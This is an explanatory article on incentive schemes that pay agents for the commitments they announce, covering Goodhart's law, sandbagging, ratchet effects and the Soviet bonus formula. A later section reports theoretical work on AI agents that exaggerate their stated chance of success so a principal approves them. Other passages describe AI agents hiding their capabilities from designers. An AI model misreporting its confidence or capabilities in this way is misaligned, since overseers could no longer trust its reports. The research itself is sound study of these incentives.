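# Rewarding agents for the obligations they advertise: gaming, cheating and the design of payoffs

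## What it means to reward an advertised obligation

An advertised obligation is a commitment that a participant announces before acting and on which its payment depends. A builder who names a completion date and earns a bonus for meeting it has advertised an obligation. So has a sales manager whose bonus depends on the forecast she gave in January and the sales she made by December. The payer hopes to learn something only the participant knows and to give the participant a reason to keep the commitment. But anyone whose income depends on an announcement will choose it with that income in mind.

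"Advertised obligation" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, and the relevant work is spread across several fields. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how payments influence people whom the payer cannot fully observe. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems have applied ideas from both fields to programs that act for different owners. Separate research on targets in management and public policy documents what happens when organisations tie pay to numerical measures.

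### The four steps

Take a depot that repairs machines for a large company. Each month it deals with head office in four steps:

1. The depot announces how many machines it will return to service next month.
2. The depot does the work, or some of it.
3. At the end of the month head office measures the result by counting the machines that came back.
4. Head office pays the depot by a rule that uses both the announcement and the count.

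Head office is the principal, which sets the payoff rule, and the depot is the agent, which announces, acts and receives the payment. In the usual order that Kraus (1996) describes in *An overview of incentive contracting*, the principal first fixes a fee that depends on what it will observe, and the agent then chooses how hard to work. An advertised obligation adds the agent's announcement. If *b* is the number promised and *y* the number counted, the payoff rule is a function *w*(*b*, *y*), whereas an ordinary piece rate depends on *y* alone.

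Suppose head office pays 10 for every machine promised and takes back a fixed amount for every machine by which the count falls short. A depot that will in fact return 40 machines then receives:

| Deduction per missing machine | Promises 30 | Promises 40 | Promises 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
| 15 | 300 | 400 | 350 |

With no deduction, head office pays for the promise alone, so the depot would gain by promising even 4,000 machines. A deduction of 5 is too small to prevent this, because each machine promised beyond the fortieth still brings in 10 and costs only 5. Once the deduction exceeds 10, the depot earns most by promising the honest figure of 40.

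Head office could instead pay 10 per machine delivered and counted, whatever the depot had promised. A promise would then earn nothing, whether inflated or accurate, and head office would have little reason to rely on the figure it wanted for planning. Rules that reward both the promise and the result, including the bonus formula of a Soviet planning reform, are meant to get a useful forecast and real effort from the same payment. The rule in the table does this only in part, because a depot that has promised 40 machines earns nothing for the forty-first.

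The closest published mechanism comes from computer security. In *Managing Obligation Delegation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) consider organisations whose rules oblige a user to take an action within a set time window, such as sending a report to an examiner three days before a meeting. The system can detect whether the user has acted but cannot force them to act. An overloaded user may offer the obligation to colleagues, who bid for it and earn credits for fulfilling it. The credits depend on a trust rating, which is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) for a user who has fulfilled *r* obligations and violated *s*. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a user who has fulfilled eight obligations and violated two has a rating of 0.75.

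In their simulations, delegation with these incentives led to more fulfilled obligations than the alternatives. The simulated users followed behaviour profiles written by the experimenters, so the result is weak evidence about participants who look for loopholes. Chen and colleagues point out one such loophole: if the two users split the credit for a delegated obligation equally, someone who delegates every task and does no work still rises in the ratings. Under the formula, ten tasks completed by others would raise such a user's rating from 0.5 to about 0.86. They fix this by giving full credit to the user who does the work. Unlike the depot, their bidders do not choose how much to promise, because the content of the obligation is already fixed when they take it on.

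### Promise and obligation

*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) separates two ideas that the phrase "advertised obligation" combines. It defines a promise as an apparent intention that an agent has put on record for someone other than itself. The intention need only be apparent, so it counts as a promise whether the promiser firmly means it, means it only at the moment of speaking, does not care either way, secretly intends something incompatible, or is telling a lie that everyone can see through. When the depot manager tells head office "40", head office holds a promise whatever the manager has in mind.

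An obligation is harder to define, and Bergstra and Burgess decline to define it fully. They treat it provisionally as an intention that an agent feels is necessary because of a law with sanctions, the expectations of others or a personal code. They hold that promises are local, meaning that each has one source with the information to resolve conflicts among its own promises, whereas obligations can come from many sources at once and contradict one another. They therefore conclude that a law-giver who wants compliance would do better to obtain a promise than to impose an obligation. They accept that a promise may create an obligation to keep it, but deny that a promise is nothing more than that obligation.

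An advertised obligation starts as an agent's promise about itself, and it becomes binding when the payoff rule penalizes the agent for failing to do what it announced. The argument from locality is that head office has good reason to ask the depot for a figure instead of dictating one, because the depot knows its own workshop. For Bergstra and Burgess, the value of a promise depends on trust, which grows or shrinks with the promiser's record. Payment adds a second reason to believe the promise, but it also gives the depot a new motive to distort the figure, which weakens the case for asking.

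Something must also bind the agents to the arrangement. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists the main candidates: concern for reputation, legal contracts enforced by a third party, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the agreed terms when set conditions are met. The principal must be bound too, since a payoff rule is itself a promise to pay. *K-Implementation* (2011), which studies an outside party that can influence others only by offering them money, assumes that the participants can be sure of receiving it. Agents can also use formal contracts to commit to paying one another, without a principal.

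### What the principal cannot see

Head office would not need an elaborate payoff rule if it could watch every mechanic and knew the depot's capacity. Kraus describes the contract net protocol, an early method for sharing tasks among computers, in which a manager announces a task and other machines bid for it. The machines share a goal, so they report their capabilities correctly and do their best unprompted. Kraus contrasts them with contractors that have their own goals. The manager then has to design one mechanism that makes the contractors reveal their capabilities honestly and another that makes them work well without close observation.

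Economists distinguish between hidden action and hidden information. In hidden action, or moral hazard, the agent chooses something that affects the result and that the principal cannot observe, such as how much care to put into a repair. In hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant before it agrees to anything, such as how many machines it could repair if it tried. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) proposes the same terms for systems of AI agents, whose designers must get them to disclose what they can do and to take actions that require effort but serve the designer. An advertised obligation involves both problems, because the announcement draws on hidden information and the delivery depends on hidden action.

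*Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) proves a limit on what payment by results can motivate. In its model, a project succeeds or fails, and each agent decides whether to make a costly effort. The principal sees only the outcome, so an agent receives the same payment for a given outcome whether or not it worked. The agent therefore works only if its effort raises its expected payment by at least the cost of the effort. So some contract can motivate a given group of agents unless the group includes a member whose effort is costly and does not change the chance of success. At the depot, if a second safety test takes time and does not change the monthly count, no payment based on the count will motivate anyone to run it.

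A fact is verifiable if an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, can establish it. A foreman may see that a repair is shoddy and still be unable to prove it to an outsider. Bergstra and Burgess treat whether a promise has been kept as relative to the observer, so the depot may regard a machine as repaired while the factory that receives it disagrees. Payment requires a single answer, so the parties have to agree on a performance measure, which is the observed quantity used to decide whether and how far the agent met the obligation. Verifiable quantities are often cruder than what the principal cares about.

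A payoff rule is incentive compatible if the agent does best by announcing truthfully. The table's rule with a deduction of 15 has this property if the depot knows exactly what it will deliver and the count is right. *Contract Theory Approach to Incentivizing Market and Control Design* (2017) gives a more general construction, named after the economist Theodore Groves, for a market in which a utility computes a price from what participants report about themselves. An additional reward gives every participant the same revenue as the utility. A false report then produces a price that is wrong for the participant who made it, so nobody gains by lying. However, these rewards must be funded on top of the other payments.

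### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about paying for a measured quantity comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 conference paper on British experience, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with audit in British universities.

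The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart described a failure of inference, in which a relationship found in past data breaks down when policymakers begin to rely on it. The popular form is closer to the work of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who, as Manheim recounts, studied how people exploit the measures used to judge them. Manheim's example is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and then grades students on how many they ask. The students ask more questions, some of which get in the way of learning.

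Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a goal and its measure can fail under optimisation. With the depot's company as the illustration, they are:

- Regressional: choosing the depot with the highest count partly means choosing the depot that had a lucky month.
- Extremal: counts track good work in the ordinary range, but a depot with an enormous count may be one that receives only trivial faults.
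- Causal: well-run depots have tidy files, so head office sends its own clerks to tidy everyone's files, and repairs do not improve.
- Adversarial: the depot has goals of its own and acts on the count, or on whatever feeds into it, to serve them.

Only the adversarial variant requires an agent who responds strategically. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, and causal effects from the principal's intervention alone. A disappointing result is therefore not enough to show cheating. Suppose that luck varies as much between depots as ability does, and that both follow a normal distribution. A depot that counts 20 machines above the average is then, in expectation, only 10 machines better than the average, without any cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Manheim and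 Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the forecast but the measure stays just as noisy.

Paying by the measure falls under what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, a branch of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The name comes from a story, perhaps legendary, that officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the agent's goal after the incentive is its old goal plus the principal's measure. That sum does not include the principal's actual goal, so the agent has no reason to pursue it except where it coincides with the other two terms.

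In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the harm depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The law is more likely to apply when the tail is long. A company whose depots can miscount by at most a machine or two is therefore at less risk than one whose depots could find a way to add hundreds to the count.

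### Where gaming can enter

Gaming is any action that raises the agent's payment without a matching gain in what the principal values. It need not be planned. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents can stumble into the failures of a measure as well as exploit them on purpose. At the depot, opportunities for gaming arise before anyone starts work.

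The manager knows the backlog, the state of the tools and who will be on leave, while head office knows last year's totals. If head office pays a flat 500 for any promise kept, a manager who expects to return 40 machines announces 25. Announcing less than one expects to achieve, so that the obligation is easy to meet, is called sandbagging. If head office instead pays per machine promised and deducts too little for shortfalls, the same manager is tempted to announce 50.

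Head office may decide to pay only for improvement. It then needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the obligation. If the baseline is the previous month's output, the depot can hold back five finished machines at the end of April and release them in May. Its count is then 35 in April and 45 in May instead of 40 in each month, and head office pays for an improvement of ten machines that required no extra work. The depot may also permanently limit its output for fear that a strong month will raise the next target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

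The terms of the promise also differ from its purpose. The company wants machines that keep running, but the terms cover only machines that leave the workshop. A depot short of its number in the last week will fix loose belts and leave seized gearboxes for later. The repairs are real, but the depot has shifted effort from what head office values to what it measures. This is distortion, which economists study in multitask theory.

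A depot can also promise more than it can deliver. Suppose half of its mechanics have resigned and it can return only 20 machines, but it promises 40 and receives 400 in advance. With a deduction of 15 for each missing machine, it owes back 300 and keeps 100, less than the 200 it would have earned by promising 20. But if head office can recover no more than 100, the depot keeps 300 and earns more by overpromising. This ceiling on losses is called limited liability. One remedy is a deposit, which the agent hands over in advance and forfeits on breach.

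Finally, a depot can cheat in its report. Head office seldom sends someone to count the machines and relies on the depot's own log. A depot that returned 40 machines can therefore promise 50, log 50 and collect 500, even though the rule was supposed to make 40 its best promise. This is falsification, which changes the report or the measurement without changing the performance.

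## Choosing what to promise

Suppose head office gives a large depot a monthly target, pays 50 for reaching it and adds 1 for every machine above it. For the same work, a depot that can return 100 machines earns 50 if its target is 100, 70 if its target is 80 and nothing if its target is 101. If head office consults the depot's manager before setting the target, she has good reason to say that 80 machines would be a fine result.

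Before the reforms of 1965, the Soviet state rewarded its managers by much the same formula, according to *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993), a thesis on Chinese state enterprises that also reviews the Soviet schemes. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes how, under this formula, the manager tries to convince the planners that output will be low. The planners hire experts to find out what the enterprise can do, but the two sides still argue over the target. A manager who beats the target by a wide margin also risks a higher one next time, which is known as the ratchet effect.

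Weitzman objects to dropping the target and paying for output alone because a planned economy needs the forecast itself. A tractor factory has to know roughly how many gearboxes will arrive. Too few can stop production, and unexpected extras are worth little. The planners therefore need a rule under which a manager profits from naming a high figure, but only if the figure is right.

### The Soviet bonus formula of 1971

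Soviet planners launched such a rule in 1971 and made it mandatory, though enterprises were still changing over to it several years later. Weitzman's model, an idealised version of the official procedure, has three stages:

1. The planners give the enterprise a tentative target *t*, a bonus fund *F* for meeting it, and three coefficients, α (alpha), β (beta) and γ (gamma).
2. The enterprise chooses its own target *b*, which may be higher or lower than *t*. The fund for meeting it rises or falls by β for each unit of difference.
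3. The enterprise produces *y*. The planners add α for each unit above *b*, or deduct γ for each unit below it.

The payoff rule is therefore:

- *w*(*b*, *y*) = *F* + β(*b* − *t*) + α(*y* − *b*) if output reaches the announced target;
- *w*(*b*, *y*) = *F* + β(*b* − *t*) − γ(*b* − *y*) if output falls short.

The depot's earlier rule with a deduction of 15 is the special case where α is zero, β is 10 and γ is 15. A positive α also rewards output beyond the promise.

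Weitzman shows that an enterprise that knows its output does best to announce it exactly, provided that 0 < α < β < γ. While the promise is below true output, raising it by one unit means that unit is paid at β instead of the lower rate α. Once the promise equals true output, promising another unit earns β but incurs a larger penalty, γ.

Take an enterprise that will produce 100, with a tentative target of 80, a fund of 80 and β at 1. Its bonus depends on the other two coefficients:

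| Announced target | α = 0.5, γ = 3 | α = 1.2, γ = 3 | α = 0.5, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 102 | 95 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 80 | 80 | 102 |

In the first column, the enterprise earns most by promising the honest figure. In the second, α exceeds β, so a unit earns more if it was not promised, and the enterprise gains by sandbagging. It would promise well below 90 if the planners let it. In the third, the penalty for a shortfall is smaller than the reward for a higher promise, so the enterprise exaggerates. Soviet planners understood that α should be below β and γ above it, and their published instructions required a gap of at least 30 per cent of β in each direction.

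The tentative target does not affect the manager's choice of what to announce. If the planners had set *t* at 95 and left the fund at 80, every entry in the table would be 15 lower and the best announcement would still be 100. A manager still gains by talking the planners into a low *t* or a generous *F* beforehand. But a planner who misjudges the enterprise will overpay or underpay it and still get an accurate forecast, which was not possible under the old formula.

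### When output is uncertain

Few managers know their output exactly. Suppose instead that the manager knows only how likely each level is, and that she wants the highest bonus on average. She considers raising her promise by one unit. If output turns out to reach the higher figure, she gains β − α, because the unit counts as promised instead of as a surprise. If output falls short, she loses γ − β. She should keep raising the promise until the two possibilities balance, which happens when

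P(*y* ≥ *b*) × (β − α) = P(*y* < *b*) × (γ − β).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the best promise is the one that she will meet with probability

P(*y* ≥ *b*) = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, this probability is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If every output between 80 and 120 is equally likely, the enterprise reaches at least 88 four times in five, so its best promise is 88, with an expected bonus of 92. Promising the average output of 100 would bring an expected 87.5, because the heavy penalty would apply half the time. Promising 80, which it is certain to reach, would bring 90.

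So the manager announces 88 although she expects 100. This looks like sandbagging, except that the planners chose the safety margin when they set the coefficients, and they know the manager thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of reaching her figure. If they prefer a figure with even odds, they can lower γ to 1.5, and she will announce 100. The smallest gaps that the Soviet instructions allowed between β and the other two coefficients, 30 per cent on each side, also produce even odds. Raising α or γ makes promises more cautious, and raising β makes them more ambitious.

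The planners cannot recover the rest of the manager's knowledge from a single number. An enterprise that is equally likely to produce any amount between 80 and 120 announces 88, and so does one that is equally likely to produce any amount between 86 and 96, although the first produces 100 on average and the second 91.

### Risk, effort and the size of the coefficients

A manager who dislikes risk promises less. Weitzman shows that her chance of meeting the target is then at least (γ − β)/(γ − α), but planners who do not know her attitude to risk cannot tell how much higher it is. The effect may be modest. A common model of moderate risk aversion assumes that every doubling of the bonus is worth the same to her. If the bonus is also her only income, in the example she would announce about 86.7 instead of 88 and meet that target 83 per cent of the time.

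The option of working harder can raise the best promise. Weitzman supposes that the manager can make up a missing unit through extra work, at a personal cost equivalent to losing some amount of bonus. If that amount is less than γ, she would rather do the work than pay the penalty, and the cost of the work replaces γ in the formula. With a cost of 2 per unit in the example, the probability of meeting the best promise without extra work falls from 0.8 to two-thirds, and that promise rises to about 93. When output would otherwise fall short, she works harder to close the gap, so the planners can rely on getting at least what she promised.

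Later economists let the cost of effort rise as the manager works harder. In Miller and Thornton's version, which Wang summarises, the manager chooses a target, learns how lucky she has been, and then decides how hard to work. She stops short of the target if her luck is very bad, exceeds it if her luck is very good, and over a range in between works just hard enough to meet it. Miller and Thornton conclude that the formula still leads her to announce what she expects to achieve.

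Rees, whose analysis Wang also reports, disagrees with Weitzman on one point, arguing that when managers find effort burdensome, putting the coefficients in the right order is not enough to reveal what the enterprise could produce. The planners also have to set β to match the manager's trade-off between income and effort. The two results are compatible, because a manager can forecast her output honestly and still plan to produce less than she could. The formula is better at getting accurate forecasts than at revealing spare capacity.

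Weitzman advises basing the coefficients on what each unit is worth to the economy. β should reflect the value of a promised unit, α the value of an unexpected one, and γ the loss when a promised unit fails to arrive. Suppose a machine that the depot has promised is worth 1 to the company. An unexpected machine is worth 0.5, because no operator is free to use it, and a missing machine causes a loss of 3, because other equipment stands idle. Then β should be 1, α 0.5 and γ 3, and 88 is both the best promise for the depot and the best figure for the company to plan on. Weitzman expects γ to be high for raw materials and basic parts, since a shortage of them spreads through every later stage of production. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously studied how to set the coefficients.

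Only the ratios between the coefficients matter unless effort plays a part, in which case Weitzman says the coefficients should equal the social values themselves, so that the enterprise is paid the full value of each promised unit. This may be too generous if money transferred to an enterprise has a social cost, for instance because taxes distort the economy. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) assumes such a cost and studies a simpler payment per unit of output. If a unit is worth 1 and each rouble paid out costs society an extra 0.25, the best payment per unit is 0.8 when the planner knows how productive the enterprise is. When the planner does not know, the best payment is lower, because a high rate also gives a large surplus to enterprises that could have produced cheaply.

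### More than one plan

The analysis so far assumes that the enterprise cares about only one period. The Soviet authorities meant to fix the targets and coefficients for five years at a time, which Weitzman thought would weaken the ratchet effect but not remove it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extends the analysis to two periods, with planners revising the tentative target based on past output. Wang explains that the enterprise has no reason to lie about its plans in this model, because its announcement doesn't affect the revision. It holds back some output and honestly announces the lower figure.

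Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, defends revising targets because a single announced number can convey only limited information, and past output adds some of what it leaves out. In Wang's account, Holmstrom's remedy is to raise the bonus fund along with the tentative target. Suppose the planners raise *t* from 80 to 90 after a good year. If the fund stays at 80, the enterprise loses 10 whatever it announces next year. If the fund also rises to 90, the enterprise loses nothing and has no reason to hold back.

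Freixas and colleagues take the result to show that revisable targets generally do better than fixed ones. They add that the result depends on the planner committing to the revision procedure in advance, which they think planners seldom do. An enterprise that expects the target to rise and the fund to stay the same will behave like Snowberger's.

### The reform in practice

An earlier Soviet attempt gives some reason for doubt. The 1965 reform paid enterprises more for adopting a higher plan than for exceeding a lower one by the same amount. Yet the economist Ellman, whom Wang cites, observed that enterprises kept choosing slack plans. The usual explanation was that the scheme's designers had overlooked uncertainty and the cost of effort. Its failure led to the 1971 formula.

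Evidence about the 1971 formula is thin and mostly anecdotal. Weitzman knew of scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it. Soviet journalists reported that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the bonus rules after an unforeseen event. This uncertainty matters because the argument for honesty assumes that γ will apply to a shortfall. Weitzman also notes that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. A manager who expects such an adjustment has less reason to respond to the coefficients.

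Conn observed in 1979, as reported by Wang, that Soviet managers mostly kept the planners' tentative target as their own. Conn suggests that lowering the target might have damaged a manager's career, while raising it meant more risk and more work. Conn also suggests that the planners may have built any expected increase into the tentative target to hold bonuses down.

If Conn is right, the planners learned little from the second stage of the procedure that they had not already told the enterprises in the first. This does not refute Weitzman's algebra, because his model leaves out careers and he allowed for risk and effort himself. But it suggests that a bonus formula had only a weak influence on managers whose superiors controlled so much else. The model also assumes that output figures are accurate, and Soviet enterprises sometimes falsified theirs.

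Weitzman thought the idea might apply elsewhere. His example is an American government contract to build a pilot nuclear reactor, partly to learn what such a reactor costs. Under an ordinary cost-sharing contract, the firm bears some fraction of any overrun and keeps a smaller fraction of any saving, so it pads the estimate. The Soviet formula works for costs if a lower forecast is treated like a higher target. With the same coefficients as before, a firm that expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110 gives up 10 in its planned bonus and gets back only 5 for the saving. If it forecasts 90, it gains 10 but pays 30 for the overrun.

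Similar contracts later appeared in formal models of procurement. Sikdar's *Targets & Resources* describes two from 1986. In McAfee and McMillan's, firms bid for a government contract and the winner bears a fraction of any cost above its bid. In Laffont and Tirole's, a supplier with private knowledge of the project announces an expected cost, and the best contract adjusts the supplier's payment in proportion to the overrun. Companies have also used forecasts to set pay. At IBM Brazil, according to Jacob Gonik, the bonuses of sales staff depended on their own forecasts as well as their sales.

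### When the promise also decides who gets resources

Planners usually want to act on the announcement as well as know what to expect, for instance by sending new equipment to the enterprise that will make best use of it. Loeb and Magat, and later Conn, showed that enterprises may then stop answering honestly under the formula. Wang explains that an enterprise can get more capital by overstating what it could do with it, and may gain more from the extra output than it loses through the penalty for missing an inflated target.

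Suppose that two enterprises each produce 100, and that the planners will give one new press to whichever announces more. The press would raise output to 120 at the first enterprise or 125 at the second. The coefficients are again 0.5, 1 and 3. If both are honest, the second enterprise gets the press and the first earns 100. But if the first announces 126, it gets the press, produces 120 and earns 126 − (3 × 6) = 108. The lie earns the first enterprise 8 more and reduces total output from 225 to 220.

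Conn concludes that when announcements guide the allocation of resources, no scheme that rewards a manager only for the output of her own enterprise can be the best incentive structure. The Groves construction avoids this problem by giving every participant a stake in the combined result. In the example, the planners could get the same effect by charging the enterprise that receives the press the gain that the other enterprise announced. The first enterprise would then pay 25 for the press and end up with 83 instead of 100, so it would no longer want to lie. The second would pay 20 and end up with 105, so it would still want the press.

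Sikdar looks for a gentler remedy in a setting where an agent announces a target to win funding. Agents are either more or less able, and the principal wants to give more money to the more able ones. An agent who announces a low target receives modest funding and keeps half of the output. An agent who announces a high target receives generous funding and also keeps half if output reaches the target. If output falls short, the principal first takes up to half the target amount, and the agent keeps whatever is left. With a high target of 100, an agent who produces 80 therefore keeps 30 instead of 40, and one who produces 50 or less keeps nothing but doesn't have to pay the principal any extra money.

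When output depends only on ability, funding and effort, this contract sorts the agents correctly. When luck also matters, the principal can still get able agents to announce the high target, but less able ones may announce it too, because a lucky result can bring a weak project close to the target and the floor at zero limits the loss from an unlucky one. The contract still works if luck plays a small enough part, and lump-sum deductions for missing the target help when its part is larger. Sikdar's results are theoretical, but the contract resembles many real funding arrangements in which applicants promise results to people who cannot judge the project.

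### The fair play principle

While Western economists were studying the Soviet bonus formula, a group in Moscow was developing a more general account of honest planning. In 1969, V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences formulated what he called the fair play principle. Its central idea, as Novikov (2026) explains in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey comparing the Soviet and Western traditions, is that planners should assign each participant the plan that would be best for that participant if its report were true. A participant who trusts the planners to do this gains nothing by reporting falsely.

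Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that honesty is every participant's best choice, whatever the others report, if and only if the planners assign each participant the plan from a menu that is most attractive to it under the circumstances it reports. The menu may depend on what the others report but not on what the participant itself reports.

Weitzman's formula meets the condition because the planners first publish the whole list of targets and bonuses, and the enterprise then picks the entry it likes best. The contest for the press fails it because when the first enterprise reports honestly that it could produce 120 with the press, the planners give it the option worth 100, although the option worth 108 was open to it. The charge of 25 repairs the mechanism by making the press less attractive to that enterprise than going without, so the planners assign it what it would have chosen.

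Burkov's principle resembles the revelation principle of Western mechanism design, by which whatever a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium, some mechanism with honest reporting can achieve too. The Moscow school usually judges a mechanism by its worst result over everything the planners don't know, while Western theorists more often average over probabilities. The school's claim that honest mechanisms are also the most efficient holds less generally than the revelation principle. Some fair play mechanism always does at least as well as any other when there is a single participant, but with several participants the school has proved the claim only for particular problems, such as dividing a resource or combining expert opinions. In general, a fair play mechanism may do worse than the best available one.

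Novikov finds that the papers by Weitzman and Holmstrom do not cite Burkov's school, and that the school's own 2021 survey does not cite Weitzman or Holmstrom. The two groups thus studied incentives in Soviet-style planning for decades without using each other's results. Novikov works in Burkov's tradition and used language models to help collect the material, so Novikov's judgements about who proved what first are worth checking independently.

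### Acting on a scored report

Planners can use the fair play principle to keep reports honest. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what a principal should do when it cannot get honest reports. In their main example, an AI agent states how likely it is to succeed at a task, and the principal uses that statement to decide whether to let the agent proceed. A strictly proper scoring rule later rewards the agent for accuracy, so an agent that cared only about its score would do best to report its true belief. But the agent also values permission to act, and the principal can neither change the score nor charge for permission.

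The conflict is the same as in the contest for the press. Lovén and Tarkoma credit earlier work, by Boutilier and others, with showing that a reward for the decision can destroy honest reporting. They add that the principal causes this by choosing well. An ideal principal approves every agent whose probability of success is above some threshold and refuses every agent below it. An approval rule that rises in a straight line with the report cannot separate agents this sharply, and any rule that does makes some agents exaggerate.

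They illustrate this with the Brier score, under which a false report lowers the agent's expected score by the square of the distance between report and belief. The principal wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the same scale. If the principal approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a true chance of 0.2 will report 0.4, because it loses 0.04 by lying and gains 0.09 from approval. Under this rule, every agent with a true chance above 0.1 will be approved.

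The solution is to set the bar at 0.7. An agent with a true chance of exactly 0.4 would have to exaggerate by 0.3, which would lower its payoff by 0.09, so it is indifferent between exaggerating and reporting honestly. Agents with a lower chance would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so they report honestly. Those between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and get approval. The principal therefore approves exactly the agents it would have approved if it could read their beliefs, even though many of the reports are false.

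Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as approval is worth less to the agent than what it would lose by exaggerating all the way to certainty. In the example, that limit is 0.36. The principal can set the right bar without knowing how many agents of each kind there are, but does need to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy. If the principal misjudges this, the bar will be in the wrong place.

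The chance of approval can climb gradually between 0.4 and 0.7 instead of jumping suddenly at the bar, and the rule will sort the agents equally well if the climb is steep enough. In the example, to do so, any continuous rule must somewhere raise the chance of approval by at least 6.7 percentage points for each 0.01 added to the report. A gentler rule misjudges some agents just above 0.4, but the loss is tiny if the rule is only slightly too gentle.

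These theorems are about agents that calculate perfectly, and Lovén and Tarkoma do not test them on real AI systems. The false reports may also harm anyone else who relies on them, since a reader who sees 0.7 cannot tell whether the agent's true belief is 0.45 or 0.65. A principal who could charge for approval could restore honesty by charging the agent exactly what approval is worth to it. But as long as the bar is feasible, this would not improve the principal's own decisions.

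## Shifting the baseline or the next target

The ratchet effect and baseline manipulation both arise because an agent's current behavior helps set the standard for its later pay. The agent may hold back to keep its next target low, or make things worse before it is paid for improving them.

### Hiding ability from head office

Suppose head office deals with a depot for two months and pays a bonus of 1 for every machine above a quota. Half of the company's depots are able and half are less able, and only the manager knows which kind hers is. Repairs also cost the depot effort, measured here in the same units as the bonus:

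| | Cost of returning 50 machines | Cost of returning 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Able depot | 12.5 | 50 |
| Less able depot | 25 | 100 |

These figures assume that cost rises with the square of output. In a single month, an able depot does best by returning 100 machines and a less able one by returning 50. Head office sets the quota at 25. The less able depot's bonus is then 25, which just covers its costs, so it would not accept a higher quota. The able depot earns a bonus of 75, has costs of 50 and keeps 25.

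After the first month head office looks at the count. If the depot returned 100 machines, it must be able, so head office raises the quota to 50 and the depot only breaks even. If the depot returned 50 and head office takes it for a less able one, the quota stays at 25. The able depot therefore faces this choice:

| Machines returned in the first month | Kept in the first month | Kept in the second month | Total |
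|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

By holding back, the depot gives up 12.5 now and gains 25 later, and the company goes without 50 machines.

The figures follow the model of Freixas and colleagues, in which the principal cannot commit to keeping future terms unchanged. If head office promised in the first month never to raise the quota, the manager would be right to doubt it, because head office gains by raising the quota once it has seen 100 machines. A less able depot gains nothing by hiding its ability, since it breaks even in the second month whatever head office believes. An able depot compares the immediate cost of hiding with the value it places on the later surplus. In the example, it would stop hiding if money in the second month were worth less than half as much to it as money in the first.

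Head office may anticipate this. If every depot returns 50 machines, head office can't tell from the count which depots are able, and has to set the second month's terms knowing only that half of them are. Suppose a machine is worth 1.25 to the company and raising each unit of bonus costs it an extra 0.25. The best bonus then falls to about 0.94, and an able depot keeps about 22 in the second month instead of 25. Hiding is still profitable, but it becomes less so as more depots do it, so in the model able depots hide only part of the time for some weights placed on the future.

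Head office can discourage hiding by raising the first month's bonus, because a depot that holds back then gives up more. In the example, the bonus would have to reach about 1.41, which is more than a machine is worth. Freixas and colleagues find that the best first-period bonus is usually at least as high as it would be in a one-off relationship, but that the planner may still do better to let able firms hide. A harsher option is to set terms that less able firms refuse. An able firm could then hide only by producing nothing, and would give up more by doing so. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best policy even when the planner would keep both kinds of firm working in a one-off relationship.

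In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri reach a similar result for a firm and a worker whose relationship may continue indefinitely. When both are very patient, the firm either never learns how productive the worker is or dismisses an unproductive worker at the start. The problem can also arise when workers have no private knowledge of their own ability. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, neither side knows at first how hard the job is. A worker who secretly shirks leads the employer to think the job is hard, and so gets better terms later.

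### Tree planters and warehouse workers

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested the ratchet effect at a tree-planting company that pays by the tree. The manager normally inspects the land, sets a higher rate for steep or rocky ground, and keeps that rate until the crew has finished. For the experiment he chose pairs of similar blocks. On the control blocks he committed to a rate as usual, in this case 16 cents a tree. On the trial blocks he told the planters that he had not had time to inspect the ground. He said they would start at 16 cents, and if their average output over the first two or three days fell below that on the control block, he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

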